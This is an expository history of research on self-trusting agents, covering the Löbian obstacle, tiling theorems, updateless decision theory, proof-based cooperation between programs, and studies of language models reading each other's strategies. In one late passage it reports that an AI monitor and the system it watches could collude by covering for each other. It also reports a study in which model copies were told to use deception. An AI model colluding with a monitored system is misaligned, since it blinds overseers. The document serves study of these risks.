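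Even before the chain ends, each successor has a weaker logic than its parent, which is a drawback because the usual purpose of building a successor is to get something more capable. For example, T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, which an agent limited to T₂ can't prove however fast it runs.

### Two ways to keep the chain going

The paper's first way out is an infinite sequence of systems in which each system supports trust in the next and none is the last. The idea is easiest to follow in a version that deals only with consistency. It uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA. Let PA₁ be PA plus "PA is consistent", let PA₂ be PA₁ plus "PA₁ is consistent", and so on. The system Sₙ consists of PA and one extra axiom:

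> If ZFC is inconsistent, and k is the smallest code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then PA with subscript k − n is consistent.

Each Sₙ can prove that the next system, Sₙ₊₁, is consistent, by considering two cases. If ZFC is consistent, then so is Sₙ₊₁, because ZFC proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Sₙ₊₁ contained a contradiction, ZFC could prove that too, and would itself be inconsistent. If ZFC is inconsistent, the extra axiom of Sₙ provides one more level of consistency than Sₙ₊₁ needs. The subscript starts at k and goes down by one each generation. If ZFC is in fact consistent, no such k exists, so the countdown never reaches zero. The construction relies on the systems being unable to prove that k doesn't exist.

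Consistency is enough for goals such as "no reactor ever overheats". If a reactor did overheat, a finite calculation could confirm it, contradicting the successor's proof that it wouldn't. Goals such as "someone eventually presses the button" require each system to prove that everything the next system proves is true, because no finite calculation can confirm that a button stays unpressed forever. Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that the systems in any such infinite sequence must prove false statements about the ordinary whole numbers.

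Yudkowsky explained the reason informally in a 2013 note on what he called the procrastination paradox. An agent has to make sure a button gets pressed, and each day it can press the button or leave it for tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, and that whatever tomorrow's agent proves is true. It concludes that it doesn't need to press the button today. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

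The second way out, which the paper calls parametric polymorphism, uses one system for every generation. Fallenstein's idea was to add to PA a symbol κ (kappa) for an unspecified whole number, along with this rule for every sentence φ(κ):

if the system proves φ(κ), then, provided that κ > 0, φ(κ − 1) is true.

Suppose the goal is that nothing bad happens for κ days. Tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that nothing bad happens in the κ days starting tomorrow. From this, the rule lets today's agent conclude only that nothing bad happens in the first κ − 1 of those days. If today's agent has also checked that nothing bad happens today, it has covered the κ days it needs to cover before acting. It can therefore approve a successor that uses exactly the same system, and so can every later agent.

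Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the rule never allows inferring φ(κ) from "φ(κ) is provable". If φ is a contradiction, the rule gives only "if κ > 0, then this system is consistent", and the system can't prove that κ > 0. Interpreting κ as 0 makes the rule trivially true, so the system is consistent if PA is.

The drawback is that the agent's goal must have a horizon of κ days. If the goal doesn't mention κ, such as pressing the button, the parent can conclude from the successor's proof only that someone presses the button *if κ > 0*. If the parent could act on that weaker conclusion, the agent before it would get "if κ > 1", and the chain would run down as before. The agent also can't rule out that κ is 0, in which case "nothing bad happens for κ days" guarantees nothing. People outside the system know that its theorems hold for every value of κ, but the agent can't use that fact.

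### Probabilities and limited time to think

A real machine would be uncertain about its surroundings and have limited computing power. The paper contains only a very crude extension to probabilities. In the comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky called the probabilistic case an even more important problem than the Löbian obstacle and wrote that the paper didn't even partially solve it.

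Once PA proves a sentence, no further information can undo the proof, whereas an action that looks 99% likely to succeed may look only 10% likely to succeed after one more observation. A suggester can't establish a falsehood by choosing which valid proofs to present, but it can make a bad action look good by choosing which true evidence to present. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that the division into suggester and verifier wouldn't work for agents that maximise expected utility.

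A separate problem is that a bounded agent lacks the computing power to examine every option and take the best. It could accept any option above some threshold, but this rule is too weak, because it would allow a successor that just clears the threshold even if a much better one were available. The third candidate was Schmidhuber's rule of switching to a new program when switching is provably better than carrying on, which Yudkowsky considered underspecified.

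Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, observed on LessWrong in April 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold in general for probabilistic reasoning. Löb's proof chains together statements about provability, and with probabilities, confidence can fall at each step. An agent that is 99% sure of A, and 99% sure that A implies B, is committed only to being at least 98% sure of B.

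This doesn't help every probabilistic agent. If an agent is certain what its own probabilities are, and can prove that it is, Löb's argument still works with "has probability at least 99%" in place of "is provable", because nothing is lost when the proof moves to the agent's beliefs about its beliefs. To avoid the obstacle, the agent's knowledge of itself must therefore be somewhat imprecise. Christiano and others had already designed a logic with this feature. Yudkowsky presented it in the March 2013 post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, but warned that the obstacle would remain until someone supplied a computable version and showed a self-modifying agent using it.

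### The dispute over whether real systems would meet the obstacle

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician, argued in the comments on the June announcement that the paper studied one model of self-improving AI out of perhaps 10¹⁰. He said one could just as well model such an AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. He preferred to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like. Yudkowsky answered that he would also be interested in a paper about an economy that builds another economy while keeping its basic prices fixed. He thought the point of a first formal model was to let people state exactly what it failed to do.

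That reply defends having some formal model, but it doesn't explain why the model should be about proof. Fallenstein, then studying mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University, gave the fullest answer in an interview with MIRI's director, Luke Muehlhauser, published as *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Fallenstein agreed that no practical AI could prove that its actions have good outcomes, but relied on the older argument that small risks add up over billions of rewrites. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success, and Fallenstein knew of no way to reach such confidence except formally checked proof.

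Muehlhauser raised an alternative from Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student, who would have started with martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their current value. Engineers use related tools to bound the chance of failure over very long periods, even when every step is partly random. Fallenstein accepted that martingales would allow slightly larger risks at some steps, but most steps would still require more confidence than testing could supply.

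Muehlhauser also pointed out that formal verification scales badly. Fallenstein expected a purpose-built AI to do better than people, because its designers could give it intuitions about code that translate easily into proofs. It also wouldn't have to prove everything about every part of its code. For image processing, where it could recover from a mistake, a proof that the program always finishes in time might be enough. Fallenstein expected a stricter standard for the code that checks whether later rewrites preserve the AI's goals.

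Later in 2013, Steinhardt set out his objections at more length in the comments on a LessWrong post by Muehlhauser about inefficiency in theoretical research. Steinhardt wrote that people predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and that nobody had explained why AI should be different. He added that computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, although no algorithm can settle such questions for every program. He thought MIRI should at least respond to the large literature on how to do this.

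Christiano agreed with Steinhardt that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of Christiano's own result. But he thought people's success with the problem made it more interesting, because no known formal framework captured an agent's reasoning that its decisions are good because its beliefs are accurate. Steinhardt replied that the difficulties Gödel and Löb had found were an odd place to start, because human reasoning seemed so far from them.

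Fallenstein thought the comparison with program analysis confused two results. Undecidability means that no method works for all programs, but programmers can avoid it by writing programs that are easy to analyse. The Löbian obstacle arises even for a trivial rewrite of a single, well-understood program. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, but doubted that it was reliable enough. Fallenstein expected that a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tried to make a billion changes to itself would end up with different values, stop working, or turn to formally checked proofs. A convincing argument that ordinary reasoning would be enough would have changed Fallenstein's mind.

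Steinhardt then described a concrete alternative, in which a program considers replacing the procedure it uses to choose actions. The program must show that, after some finite time, the replacement always yields higher utility. This may be undecidable for arbitrary procedures, but the program chooses the replacement. It can divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and record every transition that might occur between them, erring on the side of including too many. The result is a finite diagram, which an algorithm can always check.

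Fallenstein answered that the first AI in a series can't draw a diagram of the millionth, which runs on design principles that nobody has discovered yet. The first AI has to rely on a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors because its predecessor built only safe successors, and Löb's theorem blocks this argument. Fallenstein added that Steinhardt had himself used the blocked step when he assumed that a rewrite with a proof of safety is safe.

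Steinhardt's method is sound for successors whose behaviour the parent can bound in advance, and a cautious parent could build only those. Fallenstein's argument covers the remaining cases, so they still disagreed about whether an AI would ever need to approve, by proof, a successor whose behaviour it couldn't foresee. Neither could settle this with an example. Fallenstein could write down toy agents that ran into the obstacle, but not a real-world AI that did, because nobody knew how to write a real-world AI. Steinhardt considered this a serious weakness, because the examples he knew from his own work on AI and verification suggested that the obstacle wouldn't arise.

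MIRI also heard criticism directly from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. At a meeting in October 2013, he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei often called something MIRI was doing a bad strategy, according to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. Karnofsky added that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

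### The same problem in logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use formal models of rational agents in which the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that most of these models fail for agents that can think about self-referential sentences.

All three provability conditions from Löb's proof have counterparts in logics of knowledge. The counterpart of condition 3 is positive introspection, the principle that if an agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Adding a sentence such as "if I know this sentence, then P" makes Löb's theorem derivable. The standard logics of knowledge also have the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P). Together with Löb's theorem, this axiom implies that the agent knows every sentence, including contradictions.

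Logics of belief don't assume that beliefs are true. The standard one, KD45, makes the weaker assumption that an agent never believes a contradiction. Even this is too strong if the logic allows self-referential sentences, for the same reason that PA can't prove its own consistency. Ahrenbach rejects the reply that one could leave such sentences out, because game theorists already use them. They define common knowledge of a fact as a statement that the fact holds and that everybody knows this very statement.

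The proposed repair drops positive introspection and instead lets an agent believe P only if, as far as it can tell, it might know P. Requiring the agent to believe that it does know P would bring positive introspection back. A second, weaker logic requires only that the agent's evidence leave open that it knows P. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either logic.

The repair works for belief but not for knowledge, because both logics keep the axiom that known sentences are true. Let D be equivalent to "the agent doesn't know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, and so the agent wouldn't know it. The agent therefore doesn't know D, which is what D states. This proves D, and in both logics the agent knows every theorem, so the agent does know D, a contradiction. Richard Montague published essentially this argument in 1963, and it doesn't use positive introspection. The safety proofs in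 Ahrenbach's paper use models that contain no self-referential sentences, so the contradiction doesn't arise in them.

The agents of 2013 couldn't have solved the problem by dropping introspection, because in PA it follows from the ability to check proofs rather than from a separate axiom that could be left out.

### Updateless agents that have no reason to change

Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle for probabilistic agents but did not show that any of them tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit him with the observation and build on it to give what they call mathematical sketches of positive results. Their agents follow versions of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

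A puzzle called counterfactual mugging shows why this theory is a natural candidate. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent following most decision theories would refuse. Before the flip, that agent would want to rewrite itself so that it would pay. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

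The formal model describes an agent by its policy, a table that lists one action for each possible observation. A self-modifying action forces certain entries in the table. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but forces no entries. In this model, an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once, picking the one with the highest expected utility. The first theorem is that UDT 1.1 tiles if the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. The proof is that for any policy with self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so the two have the same utility in a fair world. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, which leaves no later decision to trust,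 and because no powerful agent could plan its whole life this way.

The older UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time. On observing o, it picks the action a that maximises

E(utility | "I do a when I observe o"),

where E is the average according to its original beliefs. This agent has to form expectations about its other choices, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. The second theorem states that UDT 1.0 tiles in a fair world if no situation of this kind arises. The paper's own verdict is that this assumption is "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's choices are good.

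The third theorem tries to derive trust from what the agent knows about its own decision rule. It has five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action forces one response to one other observation, and that response is not itself self-modifying. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as performing the lookalike and giving that response anyway. |
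| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent assumes that its other response will be whichever one joint planning selects, it expects at least as much utility as from the best specific pair of actions. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that choosing its other response separately gives the same result as planning both together. |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know which actions this will produce. |

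The proof compares a self-modifying action m with ordinary actions.

1. By fine-grained fairness, m is worth as much as its lookalike combined with the response that m would force.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair available.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, given that the agent's other response will be the one that joint planning selects.
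4. By action coordination, the agent would select that same response by choosing separately.
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will choose separately in this way, so the condition in line 3 adds no information. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action.

So m is never strictly better, and the agent reaches this conclusion without predicting its other response, as the Vingean principle requires. But Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe, and they describe the assumption of faith in joint argmax as almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The assumption is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which can bring back the paradoxes of self-reference unless the agent's beliefs about itself are suitably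 imprecise.

A more realistic agent would also be uncertain about mathematics it hasn't had time to work out. This creates a problem for the updateless approach, because an agent that has barely started to calculate has nearly arbitrary beliefs, and it would be foolish to stay committed to what they recommend.

Demski and colleagues look for guidance in a variant of counterfactual mugging with a biased coin, where the agent first watches some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, learning from them unless it has a reason not to. They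 have no settled account of what counts as an observation for an agent whose beliefs change just because it has thought for longer. They conjecture that further conditions on the agent's beliefs would lead to more realistic tiling theorems, which they expect to be "still woefully unrealistic".

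## 2013 to 2014: programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, a group that included Yudkowsky, Christiano and Fallenstein found a more encouraging use for Löb's theorem. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed that two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate because each proves that the other will. Löb's theorem, which had stopped an agent from trusting its successor, makes these proofs possible.

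### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one common set of payoffs, with the row player's first.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each scores 1, although each would have scored 2 if both had cooperated. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation when the same players meet many times, but a single game has no later round in which to retaliate.

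Now suppose the players submit programs instead of choosing moves directly. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move, so a player's choice of program can affect the opponent's move. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

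Two programs that always defect form a program equilibrium, but other equilibria are better for both players. Tennenholtz used a program that compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had described the same idea in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call the program CliqueBot. Two copies of CliqueBot form an equilibrium because each player gets 2 points, while a player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1.

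CliqueBot's weakness is that it defects even against a copy of itself with a renamed variable or an extra comment. If several people wrote CliqueBots independently, their programs would all defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of approved opponents, but then people would have to do all the reasoning in advance.

A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does. But if both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a later fix, in which each program skips the simulation with some small probability so that the chain eventually ends.

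### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Slepnev replaced simulation with proof in a LessWrong post, *AI cooperation in practice* (2010). In his version, each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the two programs make the same move. He had studied the logic for only four days and warned that his argument was probably wrong or incomplete, but the idea held up. Barasz and colleagues use a simpler rule, and they credit the main result about it to an unpublished draft of Slepnev's:

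> FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise, FairBot defects.

If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each one's move depends on a proof about the other's move, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent.

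Löb's theorem settles the question. Suppose two FairBots, whose source code may differ, play each other. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves each line below.

1. □A → B, from the second program's code.
2. □B → A, from the first program's code.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
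4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 1 to 3.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof it needs, and they cooperate.

Line 4 has the form □P → P, like the sentences behind the Löbian obstacle. It follows from the programs' code, because the programs make P true when they find a proof of P. Löb's theorem then implies that P is provable. When FairBot plays against itself, "FairBot cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability, so it is an instance of Henkin's sentence.

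The same argument can prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, depending on which move requires a proof. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent *defects* seems more generous than FairBot, but if two of these programs meet, the same five lines prove that both defect.

Unlike CliqueBots, FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common core that Löb's theorem applies to and that can prove both systems include it. For example, a FairBot whose axioms include "PA is consistent" cooperates with one whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent". The second FairBot would be exploitable, though, because it would cooperate with a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates only if it finds one.

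### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point it could have had. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA₁, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

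PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA is sound and so doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot also defects against CooperateBot, and gets 3 points. PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates with PrudentBot, but PA₁ can't prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, since CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent.

PrudentBot and FairBot also cooperate with each other, though the proof is longer. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. PA₁ has that assumption as an axiom, so PA₁ proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can check this proof. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot if PA proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot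 does, so the proof for two FairBots works here as well. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

The row program's payoffs are as follows.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to cooperate with its own copies. If it used PA for both conditions, cooperating with a copy would require PA to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. That would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

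Some readers might prefer FairBot to PrudentBot because FairBot doesn't exploit CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, whatever the host does. The virus is therefore effectively a CooperateBot, but nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting their friends. This example works mainly because nobody cares about the virus, and Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that caring about it would change the payoffs. Another reason to prefer PrudentBot is that DefectBots do well in a population with many CooperateBots, so they would be less likely to survive if PrudentBots drove the CooperateBots out.

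### Modal agents and the lack of a best program

CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot are all modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent plays against it and against certain simpler modal agents. Let p be "the opponent cooperates with me" and q be "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". FairBot cooperates exactly when □p holds, and PrudentBot when

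□p and □(¬□⊥ → ¬q).

The second box means that PA proves "if PA is consistent, the opponent defects against DefectBot", which is equivalent to the condition about PA₁.

Every claim about the opponent is inside a box, so the fixed-point theorem of provability logic applies. The formulas of two modal agents therefore determine the outcome of their game, and an algorithm can compute that outcome without searching for proofs. Two of the researchers wrote a program that does this and used it to check the paper's results.

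To provably cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot, a modal agent needs some test like PrudentBot's check of how its opponent plays against DefectBot. Suppose an agent looks only at how its opponent plays against it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. The agent's formula gives the same result for CooperateBot, which also provably cooperates, so the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

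No program can do best against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. Restricting the competition to modal agents doesn't help much. One modal agent, TrollBot, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which both defect against DefectBot. Other modal agents are versions of FairBot that wait for proofs in stronger and stronger systems. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with the versions that wait for proofs in strong enough systems. Barasz and colleagues didn't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they couldn't turn that expectation into a definition of the best modal agent.

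Other games also raise the problem of choosing among equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome to try to prove. If a game has several good outcomes and the players rank them differently, two programs like FairBot first have to settle which one to prove, and the theorem doesn't help them bargain. Three programs dividing a prize by majority vote also have to form coalitions. MIRI's later work on equilibria used oracles that can randomise. Barasz and colleagues concluded that the theorems show their approach to decision theory to be possible but not practical.

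### Making the proof search finite

As defined so far, FairBot isn't a program that anyone could run, because if PA doesn't prove that the opponent cooperates, the search never ends and FairBot never defects. Slepnev's 2010 programs limited the length of proofs, but the limit was too large to write out in ordinary notation. One participant in the discussion guessed that the necessary proof would have a length of about 10,000, which meant trying around 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates. Another replied that brute force could reach a length of about 50 on a home computer and 500 on a computer the size of the universe.

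Limiting the proof search also undermines the use of Löb's theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but not that it is short enough for FairBot to find. Slepnev stated a bounded version of the theorem in his 2012 draft *Loebian cooperation version 2*, but left the space for its proof blank. Barasz and colleagues wrote that bounded versions were well known among logicians and that all their own theorems would carry over to the bounded case.

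Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published a suitable theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots that search proofs of up to k characters cooperate". Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use this version:

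> **Bounded Löb's theorem.** Suppose the system proves that, for every k above some threshold, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some possibly higher threshold.

The function f must be computable and increasing, and it must eventually exceed some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k. For FairBot, f(k) is k. A proof about these programs has to mention k, but writing k takes only about log k symbols, so the search limit grows much faster than the length of the required proof. Once the limit is high enough, both programs find that proof and cooperate. Against any other opponent, they stop searching after finitely many steps.

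Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". CUPOD instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. When the limits on proof length are large, two DUPOCs cooperate and two CUPODs defect. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

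In several talks, Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly predicted defection. Most of them expected an infinite regress, in which one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on. The diagonal sentence in Löb's proof avoids the regress because a finite sentence can refer to its own proof.

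The result also holds without certainty about the opponent's move. In a probabilistic variant, each program looks for a proof that the other cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. The probability that both cooperate is then at least 2q − 1, which is 90% if q is 95%.

Bounded searches can still be impractically slow, because trying all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any search order, so two DUPOCs that try the known proof first would cooperate in a fraction of a second. A commenter on *AI cooperation in practice* had suggested that programs could give each other proofs, since checking a proof is much faster than finding one. Both ideas work well if the programmers have anticipated each other's designs, but FairBot was appealing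 partly because it didn't require that.

The theorem also turned out to cover less than Barasz and colleagues had suggested. In 2022 Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including whether a bounded PrudentBot exists and what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, which is the result provability logic gives for unlimited searches. When the searches are limited, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove that the other's search will fail, and the bounded theorem doesn't cover such cases.

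Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues resolved the DUPOC–CUPOD problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). They also wrote the theory of bounded games in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Some of their theorems still depend on the answer to an open question about how long certain proofs must be.

Duclaux and colleagues also relax the requirement that each program sees the other's exact code. Each program instead receives a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger. If developers use one AI system to monitor another, the two may face a prisoner's dilemma in which "cooperating" means covering for each other. Letting the systems inspect each other could make that easier.

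### Payor's lemma

In 2023 Critch publicised a shorter route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* explains it for a group of any size. Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates".

> **Payor's lemma.** If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", meaning that if it provably cooperates, then it does cooperate. The lemma assumes that the group cooperates once it has proved that it is trustworthy. PA proves each line of the argument.

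1. x → (□x → x). This is ordinary logic: if the group cooperates, it is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x). The first two provability conditions, applied to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. The assumption.
4. □x → x. From lines 2 and 3: the group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x). Condition 1, applied to line 4.
6. x. From lines 3 and 5: the group cooperates.

The proof uses neither a diagonal sentence nor condition 3, the principle that whatever is provable is provably provable. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch counts about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The post applies the lemma to three programs, each of which cooperates after checking that the group is trustworthy.

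Payor's lemma doesn't make any new outcome possible for programs that search for proofs in PA. Löb's theorem, in the form PA can prove, makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the lemma and the theorem have equivalent assumptions. The lemma would matter more for agents that reason with probabilities. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, a 2023 post, notes that Löb's theorem fails in theories of this kind, but that Payor's lemma needs so few rules that it holds in every normal modal logic, a broad family that includes provability logic. A probabilistic version might let programs cooperate when they are merely confident about each other. As of May 2026, LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* still described such a version only as a possibility.

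### Language models that read each other's strategies

People who have written programs for these games have mostly avoided proofs. In a 2013 tournament on LessWrong, entrants submitted arbitrary programs that could read each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers ignored that code and played randomly. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled a later tournament in which many programs just searched the opponent's code for a string that signalled cooperation, even though a program can contain such a string and still defect.

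Language models can interpret code without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models do this. They collected 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying on telltale names. Reasoning step by step raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. These scores date from 2025 at the latest, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

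Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds of either the repeated prisoner's dilemma or a grid game in which players can take coins at each other's expense. The programs received each other's code as input, and from the second stage on, each copy also received its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to use deception where it helped.

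The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The models still took each other's code into account when writing new programs between stages. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the programs written after the first stage as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

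The researchers also simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In the coin game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers.

This is only weak evidence about program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. Over ten rounds, a program can learn from its opponent's moves and retaliate, so it has little need to read the opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they report no program that searched for proofs. The program whose reasoning came closest to FairBot's played the coin game and simulated its opponent's next move before choosing its own.

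Glass's tournament used short documents in plain English as strategies instead of code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what each strategy did. One player, the dictator, either split an endowment equally or kept all of it. Every strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself. With nine strategies there were 81 decisions, and the model chose to split the endowment in 55 of them.

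Mirror, a strategy that shares with a recipient if and only if that recipient would share with Mirror, came first among the nine strategies. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. Glass's payoffs help explain the ranking. They have diminishing returns, so a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Also, only one of the strategies shares with a player who always takes.

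The model relies on reading the documents rather than on proof. That makes cooperation less sensitive to wording, but the model can misread a strategy. When Mirror meets Mirror, both follow their rule whether they both share or both take. FairBot faces a similar choice, but its rule requires a proof before it cooperates, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. Mirror's rule doesn't require a proof, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose to share although the text allowed either answer.

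## 2013 to 2016: avoiding paradox with probabilities, from truth predicates to reflective oracles

The liar sentence is no longer paradoxical if it can have a truth value of ½. In November 2012, Christiano came to a MIRI workshop with the idea of assigning a probability to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about their own probabilities. According to Yudkowsky, the participants spent a week proving that one version after another couldn't work. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that might. The same fixed-point argument later led to the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can predict programs which themselves use the device. In 2016, reflective oracles led to a solution to a problem game theorists had been working on since 1993.

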